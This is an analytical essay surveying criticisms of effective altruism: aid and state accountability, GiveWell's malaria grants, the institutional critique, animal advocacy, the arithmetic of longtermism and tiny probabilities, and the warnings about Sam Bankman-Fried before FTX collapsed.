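Deaton cites Rwanda, where he says President Paul Kagame provides health care for mothers and children and in exchange receives foreign support for an oppressive regime. Daron Acemoglu, another economist who replied to Singer, feared that when charities provide what people expect from the state, citizens lose trust in the state and the habit of overseeing it.

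The philosopher Larry Temkin took up these worries in his book *Being Good in a World of Need* (2022). Rescuing the drowning child in Singer's pond example doesn't involve warlords or corrupt officials, but aid agencies may have to pay them to reach people in need. The agencies may also hire away the doctors and administrators a poor country most needs. Temkin thinks each donor could be doing good while donors together do harm, because no single gift makes a government noticeably less accountable, but many gifts together may. He still believes we must respond to people in great need, but he no longer thinks donating is always the way to do it.

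MacAskill answered an earlier paper of Temkin's with the same main title. He points out that Temkin himself said he had offered no empirical evidence for his concerns, and that Temkin relied almost wholly on one chapter of a popular book by Deaton for facts. MacAskill adds that the dispute about aid is mostly about government money and its effect on economic growth, which has little bearing on donations for bed nets. Deaton's book supports MacAskill's argument because, as Singer notes, Deaton wrote in it that the case for aid to fight diseases such as HIV/AIDS or smallpox is strong.

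MacAskill is right that Temkin needed more evidence, but private money for nets is less separate from the state than his reply suggests, because national malaria programmes organise the campaigns that distribute them. In May 2026 GiveWell approved $276 million for nets across the Democratic Republic of the Congo, its largest grant ever, which it expects to avert 67,000 deaths. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) estimates that the grant will cover about two-thirds of the country's net campaigns from 2027 to 2029. GiveWell worries that other donors will cut back, and that planning 31 campaigns instead of 21 will overburden the national programme. Its list of main uncertainties does not include Deaton's worry that citizens will demand less of their government.

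Foreign donors, mainly the Global Fund and GiveWell, paid for the previous round of nets. GiveWell expects that 16 of the DRC's 26 provinces would have no campaign without the new grant. Anyone who rejects the grant on Deaton's grounds has to think that Congolese citizens would then make their government buy the nets, or that some other political gain would be worth tens of thousands of deaths. Either seems very unlikely over three years. Deaton could reply that a long series of such decisions, each sensible at the time, is how a state comes to leave malaria control to foreigners. As far as I know, both points could be true, which is what we would expect from Temkin's distinction between one donor and all donors.

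Deaton also asks why nobody consults the poor. Singer finds this puzzling, since nobody has to accept a cash grant and few people object to better health. The survey in Ghana and Kenya is a more direct answer. IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* suggests that using such surveys may make GiveWell one of the most democratic private foundations in the world. IDinsight ran the survey and GiveWell paid for it, so both have an interest in that conclusion. The people surveyed influenced how GiveWell weighs saving lives against raising incomes, which is more than most foundations allow, but they did not choose the programmes.

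### Wenar on harm and credit

In *The Deaths of Effective Altruism*, a 2024 article in *Wired*, the philosopher Leif Wenar accused GiveWell and its admirers of advertising the lives they save while saying little about the people their programmes hurt. Aid can attract thieves, set neighbours against each other or have medical side effects. He also objected to telling donors that they have saved a child's life when many other people, including health workers and the child's parents, had to act too.

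GiveWell makes some allowance for harm. The Ituri calculation includes a correction for "additional program benefits and downsides", which raises the total by 53%, so the researchers evidently think the extra benefits are much larger than the extra harms. But they can only subtract harms that somebody has looked for, and a donor who reads "$3,700 per life saved" learns nothing about the harms. And if duties not to harm are stricter than duties to help, a favourable total is not enough to justify a programme to someone it has injured.

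Suppose one donor buys a bed net that saves a child's life, another pays to deliver it, and neither gift would have been any use without the other. Each donor can truthfully say that the child would have died without their gift. But if each claims to have saved a life, they claim two lives between them when only one child was saved. It still makes sense to ask what would happen without one's money when deciding where to give, but the answer is a poor guide to how much credit each donor deserves.

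GiveWell tries not to claim results that would have happened anyway. The $276 million grant will buy about 92 million nets, but GiveWell counts only 46 million as additional, because the Global Fund would otherwise have bought many nets itself. Counting the same child more than once may be a more serious problem. Suppose a programme gives a million children malaria medicine every year for five years, and prevents 2,500 deaths each year. The usual method would count 12,500 lives saved. But the same frail children might be at risk every year, in which case the programme has saved only 2,500 children, five times each. GiveWell's *Are our Top Charities saving the same lives each year?* presents this as the worst case, with 80% fewer lives saved than the usual method implies.

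Wenar's article also drew replies from people outside GiveWell. Crooked Timber's *Wenar on why you shouldn’t try to help poor people* (2024) argues that many attacks on aid wrongly infer that, because a better world would not need aid, giving aid makes that world less likely. Crooked Timber's *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism* (2024) criticizes Wenar for barely mentioning the rules and institutions that make some people donors and others recipients, an odd omission because he had written a book about them, *Blood Oil*. Individuals can rarely change such rules alone, so anyone who cares about them has to turn to politics.

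### The institutional critique

The institutional critique is the charge that EA neglects political and economic institutions in favour of measurable charity. Its usual form is:

1. Effective altruists prefer causes whose results they can measure.
2. The results of political change are hard to measure.
3. Political change often does more good than measurable charity.
4. So effective altruists often fail to do the most good.

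Srinivasan argued in her 2015 review of MacAskill's book that EA does nothing to change the economic and political system that keeps people poor. The economist Acemoglu argued that growth has done more than anything else to lift people out of poverty and may depend on better institutions. He said a watchdog such as Amnesty International could therefore be worth more than a health charity, even though its value can't be measured. The philosopher Iason Gabriel shared Goldring's worry about people who are expensive to help. He argued that because effective altruists treat justice only as a means to welfare, they overlook people who live in remote places, cannot read or have disabilities.

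The first premise was truer in 2015 than it is now. Much of the movement's money now goes to preventing global catastrophes, which nobody can study in a randomised trial. Robert Wiblin disputed the premise even then in his essay *Effective altruists love systemic change*, and the movement's grants partly support his view. Coefficient Giving spent well over $100 million on criminal justice reform in the United States before spinning that work off in 2021, and it has also funded campaigns to loosen housing rules. EA donors have supported work towards pesticide bans. GiveWell directed 71% of its 2025 money outside its top charities' programmes, and its newer kinds of support include advice to governments.

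Much of that 71% is still health work, and the political grants mostly aim at particular laws. Srinivasan wants people to question capitalism, and Deaton tells his students to go to Washington or London and oppose the arms trade and trade deals that favour drug companies. Deaton has said that when he asked Singer why he never discussed the arms trade, Singer answered that it was too hard. Wiblin's examples show that effective altruists will fund politics when they can see a specific reform and a way to get it, but the examples don't show much interest in changing the system as a whole.

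The second premise is true but less damaging than it seems, because people can estimate what they cannot measure. Singer replied to his critics in *Boston Review* that effective altruists will try to assess a reform's chance of success, and will support it if its expected value is higher than that of the alternatives. Suppose a $10 million campaign has a 1% chance of winning a reform that would save 500,000 lives. It would save an expected 5,000 lives at $2,000 each, which is cheaper than the nets in Ituri. If the chance is only 0.1%, the cost rises to $20,000 a life, and the nets are much cheaper. But hardly anyone can tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance in politics.

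Effective altruists who back long-shot efforts to prevent catastrophe are in a weak position to object that radical political change is unlikely to succeed. *The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does* (2023), a collection of critical essays edited by Carol Adams, Alice Crary and Lori Gruen, includes several calls for such change. *Review of The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does* notes that revolutionaries, like longtermists, want to make a very good but very unlikely outcome slightly more likely. Revolutions can go terribly wrong, but so can a long future for humanity. The reviewer thinks that reformers and revolutionaries can both be rational on present evidence, and suggests that effective altruists study communes and other small experiments in living differently. In the book's foreword, Srinivasan values liberation movements for their "radical political imagination". Such imagination is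 useful even to someone who only wants to maximise expected value, because it can suggest options they had not considered.

Critics often support the third premise with real examples of past political change that did enormous good, but a donor needs to know what an extra dollar would do. China's economic reforms lifted hundreds of millions of people out of poverty, and no foreign charity could have bought them. Political change can also do enormous harm. People who were sure they were ending poverty have caused famines. In *Beware Systemic Change* (2015), the blogger Scott Alexander asked how anyone is supposed to know which systemic changes would help, and warned effective altruists against embracing them just to satisfy critics. His warning counts heavily against revolutions but much less against a pesticide ban, which one country can try and then repeal if it fails.

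In 2018 fifteen economists, including Deaton and Joseph Stiglitz, criticised an "aid effectiveness" craze for ignoring the root causes of poverty. Singer replied in The Japan Times (2018) that donors probably do more good by helping individuals with unmet needs than by trying to remove those causes. He had pointed out in 2015 that we sometimes do not know what the root causes are, and may be unable to change them when we do. This claim depends on present evidence and could stop being true.

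### Whether the conclusion follows

Brian Berkey argues that if all three premises are true, effective altruists already have reason to support political change where it would do more good. In his view, a critic who wants political change to have priority even where it does less good must explain why some people should go without help that donors could have given them.

The first half of this reply is an example of "EA judo", and it can be too easy. Singer's critics had predicted that effective altruists would *neglect* large reforms, and his promise that they would support the best ones does not show that the critics were wrong. Ben Kuhn uses the title of his essay, *The Slippery Utilitarian*, as a name for moves like this. If a doctor is told that he overlooks mental illness, that is a serious criticism, and promising to treat any illness he notices does not answer it. *In defense of effective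 altruism*, by the economist Eva Vivalt, is more careful. She thinks much of the criticism of the movement's choices is valid, but that the principle does not require those choices. She also knows effective altruists who have fought for same-sex marriage.

The second half depends on treating politics as another way of helping, but Deaton describes the task as stopping "the harm that rich countries do". If voters in rich countries share responsibility for unfair trade rules, then opposing those rules is part of their stricter duty not to harm people. A critic who argues this way can comfortably accept Berkey's second option, but has to show that the rules do harm and that ordinary voters are responsible for it. Voters could also oppose the rules and still pay for bed nets.

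Rubenstein argued in *Boston Review* that a movement of donors leaves poor people out of the fight against their own poverty, although activists have long demanded "Nothing About Us Without Us". She proposed a database of effective social movements, especially in poorer countries, that donors could support. Effective altruists could build one without giving up any of their beliefs.

### What happened in animal advocacy

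Most contributors to the 2023 volume write about animals, because they believe EA money has already reshaped their field. Crary, in an essay reprinted there, calls the rating groups that follow EA principles "king-makers". Organisations that score well attract donors, while others lose part of their funding or change their missions to suit the criteria. She says many advocates keep their objections quiet for fear of offending funders. If she is right, measurement has changed what existing organisations do as well as where new money goes.

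Two of the essays show what the raters may miss. Brenda Sanders and Simone de Lima argue that campaigns for plant-based meat substitutes do little in low-income Black and other minority neighbourhoods in the United States, or outside the cities in Brazil, because people there cannot afford the products or find them in shops. Effective altruists should welcome this point because it bears on what works. The reviewer accepts it but rejects the stronger suggestion that local knowledge makes other evidence unnecessary, because people can misjudge cause and effect even in their own community.

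Another contributor, David Clough, asks how anyone could compare a sanctuary that gives a few rescued animals a comfortable life with a campaign that slightly improves conditions for a vast number of chickens. An effective altruist would answer that donors have to choose anyway, and that a rough comparison is better than none. Clough's question is harder to dismiss if the sanctuary also changes visitors' minds, because nobody knows how to measure that effect.

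MacAskill similarly worries that his fellow effective altruists now feel unable to justify a campaign by the momentum it gives a movement. He cites the activist Henry Spira, whose campaign against experiments on cats at the American Museum of Natural History spared perhaps a dozen animals. The campaign was hardly worth doing by a narrow measure of cost-effectiveness, but it gave the animal movement a first victory and the momentum for later ones.

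Some EA-funded animal advocates reply that the essayists move too quickly from "you cannot measure everything" to "fund my favourite project". They say activists had been making symbolic gestures for years without much visible benefit to farmed animals. They add that EA donors supported some efforts that were hard to measure, including legal campaigns for animal rights, and made large bets on cultured meat that have achieved little so far. Corporate campaigns for better conditions also build momentum because activists keep winning them. To judge Crary's charge, one would want to know which groups lost money after the raters arrived and what those groups had been achieving.

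## Objections to longtermism and to betting on tiny probabilities

Srinivasan and Acemoglu complained that effective altruists avoid whatever they cannot measure. Critics of longtermism make nearly the opposite complaint, that effective altruists now spend heavily on preventing catastrophes because of numbers nobody can check. Nobody can test estimates about human extinction the way GiveWell can test bed nets, by comparing villages with and without them.

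### The case for strong longtermism

The best-known defence of strong longtermism, which makes the far future the overriding priority, comes from Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. By the far future they mean everything more than about a century away. They apply the view to a few large decisions, such as how a society or a donor should spend money and which career a graduate should choose. In simplified form, they argue:

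1. We should judge options by their expected value, and people's welfare counts equally whenever they live.
2. The expected number of future people is enormous.
3. Some things we can do now would predictably change how the far future goes.
4. Per dollar, the best of these do far more expected good than the best ways of helping people in the next century.
5. So, in these decisions, the best options overall are among the best for the far future.
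6. When the stakes are that high and the sacrifice is modest, we ought to choose one of the best options.

Anyone who discounts future welfare can reject the first premise. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a life a thousand years from now counts for about one twenty-thousandth as much as a life today. Greaves and MacAskill concede that even a modest discount rate would defeat their argument, but most moral philosophers think that how much someone's suffering matters doesn't depend on when it happens.

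For the second premise, if humanity lasts another million years, roughly as long as a typical mammal species, with 10 billion people per century, there will be 10¹⁴ future lives. If our descendants settle the Milky Way, there could be 10³⁶. Someone who gives that outcome a 0.01% chance must add 10³² lives to the expected total, however likely they think early extinction is. Greaves and MacAskill therefore consider 10²⁴ a cautious estimate of the expected total. They also try 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴, the last of which assumes nobody ever leaves Earth and there are no digital minds.

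An obvious objection to the third premise is that the effects of our actions fade over time. Greaves and MacAskill reply that some changes last. Extinction is permanent, so preventing it this century would matter for as long as humanity then survived. A dictatorship that used superintelligent AI to police its subjects might last nearly as long.

For the fourth premise, they compare how many lives $100 would save or add, in expectation:

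| Use of $100 | If 10²⁴ future lives | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding dangerous asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bed nets, near-term effects only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On Greaves and MacAskill's smallest estimate of the future population, only AI safety does more good per dollar than bed nets, and the AI figures have the least evidence behind them. They assume that AI has a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. The 0.1% is well below 5%, the median answer in a survey of AI researchers. The 1% is a guess, and they admit that there is no hard evidence of how much AI safety work achieves per dollar.

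### The arithmetic that critics attack

*A Case Against Strong Longtermism*, a post on the EA Forum, runs the comparison backwards. If $100 spent on nets saves 0.025 lives, and 10²⁴ future lives are at stake, then the reduction in extinction risk that does equal good is

0.025 ÷ 10²⁴ = 2.5 × 10⁻²⁶

On these terms, it would be worth spending the whole annual output of the United States on a project that cut the risk of extinction by half a trillionth of one percent, even though nobody could ever find out whether it had done so.

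The post accepts that future people matter and that existential risks deserve attention, but it objects to letting one very uncertain number settle everything. Suppose a donor can pay for malaria medicine in Nigeria, or pay legal scholars to draft a model treaty on settling space. The scholars have no track record and no influence with governments. A donor who multiplies the best guesses will fund the scholars anyway, because 10²⁴ outweighs any ordinary discount for their poor prospects. Karnofsky calls this "sequence thinking" and contrasts it with "cluster thinking", which means looking at a decision from several angles and limiting how much any one of them can count. A donor who uses cluster thinking will probably buy the medicine.

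Anyone who picks the highest of many rough estimates will also tend to pick one that is too high. A longtermist can answer that we should then lower the estimate, and the post agrees that a careful enough calculation would do this. But the donor might have to lower the treaty's estimate by a factor of many trillions to match the medicine's, and any particular discount of that size is hard to defend. An appealing alternative is to say that some probabilities are too small to act on.

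### Pascal's mugger

In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a story about betting on tiny probabilities, which *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* retells. An unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to Pascal. In return, the mugger promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that this is true. The offer is therefore worth 100 happy days in expectation, and Pascal, who maximises expected value, hands over the wallet. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger robs Pascal's descendant by citing research on existential risk instead of promising magic.

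Pascal could reply that some other stranger might reward him just as richly for keeping his wallet, so the remote possibilities cancel out. This reply works against the mugger, who gives Pascal no reason to think one reward is more likely than the other. It works less well against AI safety research, which is presumably a bit more likely to make AI safer than to make it more dangerous.

Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the willingness to give up any certain good, however large, for a tiny chance of something much better. Greaves and MacAskill illustrate it with a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives in expectation, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly save no one and let the thousand people die.

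Most people would save the thousand, but it is surprisingly hard to find a sensible rule that lets them. Suppose you can swap the certain thousand for a 99% chance of saving ten thousand, then swap that for a slightly smaller chance of saving a hundred thousand, and so on. Each swap cuts the chance by one part in a hundred and multiplies the payoff by ten. Every swap looks like a good one, but after about 2,750 of them you have a one in a trillion chance of saving an absurd number of people. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that there are only three ways to respond:

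- Accept every swap and also the final gamble. They call this recklessness.
- Refuse one of the swaps, however large the payoff, to avoid a tiny increase in risk. They call this timidity.
- Accept every swap but deny that the last gamble is better than the first. This means giving up transitivity, the principle that whatever is better than B is also better than anything worse than B.

In *Summary*, Francis gives everyday examples of the two extremes. Someone too timid would run out of toilet paper rather than risk being hit by a car on the way to the shop, and someone too reckless would borrow from a loan shark to pay for a party because their lottery ticket might win.

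A common proposal is to ignore any probability below some threshold, perhaps one in 10³⁰. But then no prize, however large, could justify an action that lowers its probability from just above the threshold to just below it. Another proposal is to put a ceiling on how much value an outcome can have. Near the ceiling, saving another trillion lives would count for almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas also show that timid theories can make a choice depend on matters it cannot affect. If value has a ceiling, for instance, whether to rescue someone could depend on how many happy people live in distant galaxies.

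None of these consequences is obviously harder to accept than fanaticism. Greaves and MacAskill call fanaticism one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail, though they tentatively think it does not. They point out that people wear seat belts against risks of about one in a million, and on their figures $1 billion spent on AI safety has a one in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. A government can act on odds like that without being a fanatic. A donor who gives $10,000 has a one in ten billion chance, and they admit that few everyday decisions depend on chances so small. The donor might see the gift as a share in a joint effort, as voters often see their votes, but that reason for giving is different from the gift's expected value.

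### Cluelessness

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman pointed out that almost everything we do changes who will exist later. If you delay a stranger by a minute, he may conceive a different child, and that child will have different descendants for as long as the line lasts. One of those descendants may become a tyrant or stop one. These unintended effects will probably be much larger than the ones you intended, and you have no idea whether they will be good or bad. This problem does not depend on small probabilities, and Lenman took it as a reason to doubt that people can base their decisions on the overall good.

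Hilary Greaves replied in 2016 that such effects cancel out in expectation, because delaying the stranger is as likely to prevent a tyrant as to produce one. This is a good reply when we have no reason to expect good effects rather than bad ones. It fails, as Greaves recognised, when we have reasons on both sides and can't tell how to weigh them.

Giving bed nets seems to be a case of that kind. A child who survives malaria in Ituri may grow up to have children. A larger population may bring more workers and more ideas, or more emissions and more animals on factory farms. Better health may strengthen the country's institutions, but if Deaton is right, foreign aid may weaken them. These effects could go on for centuries, and GiveWell's estimate of $3,700 per life saved leaves out almost all of them. Donors who prefer nets because "at least we know what they do" know only what nets do for the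 first few years. They could treat the unknown effects as zero, but longtermists can do the same and still count the benefit of preventing extinction.

Longtermists have hoped that work on existential risk escapes the problem, because we can identify some of the threats and because preventing extinction is good whatever else follows, if the future is worth having. But some effective altruists doubt that the future will hold more happiness than suffering. Attempts to reduce a risk can also increase it. For example, technology that can push asteroids away from Earth can also push them towards it, and Toby Ord, a leading writer on existential risk, thinks developing it would be a bad idea.

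Greaves and MacAskill discuss a longtermist in the Middle Ages, who would not have thought of speeding up the scientific revolution and might have spread Christianity by force. They reply that we can only act on the evidence we have, and that a decision can be rational even if later generations can see that it was wrong. That may excuse the medieval longtermist, but if people who try to steer the distant future usually get it wrong, that is part of our evidence and should lower our estimates of what today's longtermists will achieve.

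### Thorstad's simple model

The philosopher David Thorstad grants longtermists nearly everything that other critics dispute, including the use of expected value and the importance of creating happy people. He argues that even then, reducing existential risk may be worth much less than they think. In *High risk, low reward*, he starts from a model that Ord had used. Every century of human life has the same value *v*, and every century carries the same risk *r* of extinction. The chance of surviving *i* centuries is (1 − *r*)ⁱ, so the expected value of the future is

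*V* = *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If *r* is 20%, the future is worth four centuries. Now suppose that we remove this century's risk entirely but leave later risks alone. Every term loses one factor of (1 − *r*), and the total becomes *v*/*r*, or five centuries. If *r* is 1%, the total rises from 99 centuries to 100. The gain is always

*v*/*r* − *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* = *v*

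In this model, a higher risk gives us more to prevent but also means that the people we save will probably not last long, and these two effects exactly cancel if we cut the risk by a given proportion. The case for acting is therefore no stronger if we are in as much danger as longtermists often say. Ord, for example, puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. If we instead cut the risk by a fixed amount, a higher risk makes the case weaker. A cut of one percentage point is worth a whole century when the risk is 1%, but only a twentieth of a century when it is 20%.

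A century of human life is still worth a great deal. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1 billion spent on AI safety lowers the risk by one in 100,000. If the total risk is 20% in every century, and a century contains 10 billion lives, that reduction is worth 500,000 lives under the simple model, or $2,000 per life. That is about half the cost of saving a life with bed nets. The model therefore reduces the supposed advantage of AI safety from a factor of trillions to a factor of about two, but it does not show that AI safety is a waste of money.

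Longtermists can object that later centuries may be better or more populous than ours. If value grows in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, removing a tenth of this century's 20% risk is worth half a century instead of a tenth of one. If value grows with the square of that number, the figure is 4.5 centuries, which is much larger but still not astronomical.

### Three mistakes

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies similar reasoning to published estimates.

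He begins with Bostrom, who imagined a billion people living on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, or 10¹⁶ lives in all. Bostrom calculated that cutting extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives. But this is a cut in the total risk over ten million centuries, which is much harder to achieve than it sounds. To have even a one in 100 million chance of surviving that long, humanity would need to bring the risk down to about two in a million per century, roughly 100,000 times lower than many longtermists think it is now. We can do something about this century's risk, but very little about the risk a million years from now.

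Another mistake is to consider one danger as if there were no others. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated what it would cost to reduce the risk of extinction from biological catastrophes by 1%. If we prevent a pandemic, something else may still kill everybody soon afterwards. Thorstad adds these other dangers, and then assumes that the spending lowers biological risk only in this century. For one of their three ways of estimating the risk, the cost per year of life gained becomes:

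| | Total risk 20% per century | Total risk 1% per century |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate, with no other dangers | $18 to $50 | $18 to $50 |
| Other dangers included | $7,100 to $20,000 | $18 to $50 |
| Biological risk also lowered only this century | $35,000 to $100,000 | $1,800 to $5,000 |

Thorstad puts the best global health charities at about $100 per year of life, so they do better than everything in the bottom row.

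The third mistake is to assume that people will fill whatever space they have. Birth rates have fallen below replacement in most rich countries, and most demographers expect the world's population to start shrinking by about 2100. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if this continues, only another 20 to 30 billion people will ever be born. MacAskill had written of a future about a million times larger. Their chapter is in *Essays on Longtermism*, a 2025 open-access collection whose editors, Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, include the view's leading defender and one of its best critics. In another chapter, Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden argue that, in standard population models, wars and famines in the coming decades might change the number of future people by 1% to 10% as much as extinction would.

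The population forecasts are the weakest part of Thorstad's case, because nobody can predict birth rates a thousand years ahead. He also tests a model by Christian Tarsney in which humans spread through the galaxy at a tenth of the speed of light. In that model, a longtermist project beats a health charity if extinction risk stays below about 1.3% per century. If each new colony takes a thousand years to fill before it sends out ships, the limit drops to about 0.15%.

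### The time of perils

Thorstad's results depend heavily on the risk staying high. Many longtermists believe that we live in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils". They think that we can now destroy ourselves but have not yet learned to control that power, and that we will be much safer if we survive the next few centuries. If they are right, preventing extinction now protects a very long future.

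Suppose that the risk is 20% per century during the perils and then drops for good. Thorstad calculates the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk, measured in centuries of human life:

| Later risk per century | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

If the risk never fell, the figure would be 0.1. The value is astronomical only if the perilous period is short and the later risk is very low.

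Longtermists have offered several reasons to expect this. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad replies that they say little about how this would happen or why it would cut the risk a thousandfold. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues from economics that as people get richer, they value extra consumption less and safety more, so they should eventually spend enough on safety to drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments, but he notes that in Aschenbrenner's model the danger comes from consumption, whereas longtermists mostly fear new technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, and longtermists often complain that they do not.

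Others hope that settling space will make humanity safer, since one disaster is unlikely to strike several planets. That would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the total natural risk at only one in 10,000 this century. An engineered virus, or an AI that had taken over Earth, could probably reach a colony on Mars. Colonies around distant stars would be safer, but building enough of them would take many thousands of years.

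*High risk, low reward* sets aside the argument that advanced AI could end the perils, for instance by managing every other risk. This is a large gap, because many longtermists now rely on that argument. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) makes it central to his reply, *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. If there is only a 10% chance that humanity could ever reach near-perfect safety, and only a 10% chance that nothing else would kill us first, then preventing a catastrophe now is worth a hundredth of what longtermists had assumed, which is still an astronomical amount.

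Ord makes a similar point in the comments on *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the Forum post that presented Thorstad's paper. Nautiluses have survived for about 500 million years. If humanity has even a one in 400 chance of lasting as long, that chance alone gives us an expected future of more than a million years, which is what Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed. Ord also objects to the word "mistakes", because Thorstad is mostly replacing one set of modelling assumptions with another.

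I think Ord and Bentham's Bulldog are right about the arithmetic. Someone who gives a 1% chance to the most favourable case in the table, and otherwise expects the risk to stay at 20%, should value the cut at about 1.7 centuries, or 17 times what the simple model implies. Thorstad has to show that a safe future is extremely unlikely, not just cast doubt on the arguments for it. But nearly all of the value now comes from a scenario that probably won't happen, which brings back the worry about fanaticism. Ord suggests that critics would do better to accept these estimates as expected values and question whether we should act on expected values that depend so much on extreme cases. One commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's post adds that the argument used to depend only on the claims that the future is large and that some technology is dangerous, but now also depends on the claim that some technology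 can make all the others safe. People who doubt that superintelligence is possible have no reason to accept this extra claim.

### From "best" to "ought"

Even if the first five steps of Greaves and MacAskill's argument succeed, it may not follow that anyone has a duty to put the far future first. They argue that duties depend on the stakes, as in wartime, when people may have to give up comforts and even risk their lives. Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, rejects the principle that high stakes make other moral considerations insignificant. He also argues that if we neglect the far future, the people who live then may have no complaint against us, because different choices would have led to different people being born.

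Greaves and MacAskill reply that the same reasoning would excuse us from fighting climate change, which will mostly hurt people who do not exist yet. This reply is strong because few people will accept that conclusion. They are less convincing against people who refuse to let many small benefits outweigh one grave loss. A donation to AI safety gives any particular future person only a tiny expected benefit. Greaves and MacAskill compare this to voting, or to enlisting in the Second World War, where one person's contribution also makes a tiny difference to each of the others. But they concede that voting or enlisting does not usually mean passing up a chance to save many identified lives, whereas funding AI safety instead of bed nets may come closer to that.

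### If only people alive now count

Scott Alexander and the journalist Matthew Yglesias think that most of this dispute makes no practical difference, because an existential catastrophe in the next few decades would kill us, our children and our grandchildren, and that is reason enough to prevent it. The forecaster Eli Lifland doubts this, arguing that if we ignore future generations, reducing existential risk is not much more cost-effective than funding the best ordinary charities.

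Greaves and MacAskill's figures can be used to compare preventing catastrophe with buying bed nets, counting only people now alive. Suppose a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion of them. If $1 billion lowers the chance of that by one in 100,000, it saves 80,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each. Bed nets save a life for about a third of that. But if the risk from AI is 5%, as the median researcher in the survey thought, the same spending saves 4 million lives in expectation, at $250 each, and bed nets cost about 15 times as much per life. Both results depend on the guess that $1 billion would prevent 1% of catastrophes, so people who care only about those now alive can disagree about AI safety for purely practical reasons.

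They should, however, stop paying when the cost per life saved rises above that of other charities. A strong longtermist who expects 10²⁴ future lives should continue until $100 lowers the risk by less than 2.5 × 10⁻²⁶. So longtermism matters most for speculative projects that hardly anyone would fund for the sake of people alive today. It would matter more widely if, as some longtermists believe, the far future should determine nearly all our choices. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, distinguish that view from the standard case for longtermism, which covers only a few risks and a few kinds of decision.

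## Money, power and conduct in the movement

If a billion dollars could improve humanity's chance of survival, people who want to do the most good have a strong reason to seek out billionaires. Effective altruists found one in Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the crypto exchange FTX, who is now in prison for fraud. Critics have cited his crimes as evidence against EA's philosophy, organisations and leaders. Each of these criticisms needs different evidence, because a fraud can show that trustees were careless but not that anti-malaria bed nets are a poor use of money.

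### Bankman-Fried and the warnings about him

MacAskill met Bankman-Fried in 2013, when Bankman-Fried was an undergraduate at MIT, and persuaded him to "earn to give", which means taking a highly paid job to donate much of the salary. In 2017 Bankman-Fried and Tara Mac Aulay, who had run the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), founded the crypto trading firm Alameda Research. According to TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023), Alameda was an EA project from the start. The founders planned to give away half the profits, and almost all the early staff were effective altruists. One EA donor invested $6 million, and another lent $110 million in the cryptocurrency Ether.

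By April 2018 the other four managers wanted Bankman-Fried to leave. They wrote a document accusing him of gross negligence, misreporting numbers and lying for his own gain, and offered to buy him out if he resigned. He refused, so they left, along with about half of the 30 employees.

Mac Aulay and others took their concerns about Bankman-Fried to MacAskill, Holden Karnofsky and the philosopher Nick Beckstead. TIME's sources say that at least three people warned MacAskill in 2018 and 2019, and that he and Beckstead heard repeatedly that Bankman-Fried was untrustworthy and had inappropriate sexual relationships with subordinates. In an email that TIME saw, someone wrote that MacAskill had dismissed the concerns as "rumor". MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer TIME's detailed questions while an investigation was under way, and Karnofsky did not respond.

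Bankman-Fried left CEA's board in 2019, the year he started FTX. In 2022 Beckstead ran Bankman-Fried's charitable arm, the FTX Future Fund, which gave EA causes more than $160 million in under nine months. About a fifth of that went to three organisations connected to MacAskill. When Elon Musk was buying Twitter that year, MacAskill offered to introduce him to Bankman-Fried, who was interested in joining the purchase. Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill replied, "Very much so!"

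FTX collapsed in November 2022 with more than $8 billion of customers' money missing. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison. In June 2026 an appeals court upheld the conviction and an $11 billion forfeiture order. The judges did not think it mattered whether he could have repaid his customers, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Backs Bankman-Fried's 25-Year Fraud Conviction*. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026) reports that he applied for a presidential pardon the same week.

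### What the inquiries asked

Effective Ventures, then the parent body of CEA and several other EA organisations, hired the law firm Mintz to investigate. According to Robinson's *EV updates* (2023), Mintz found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known of the fraud. Halperin (2023), the former federal prosecutor who led the investigation, confirmed this summary and said his team had interviewed dozens of witnesses. Effective Ventures published no further details, citing confidentiality and legal privilege. It repaid $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, and announced it would turn its projects into independent organisations.

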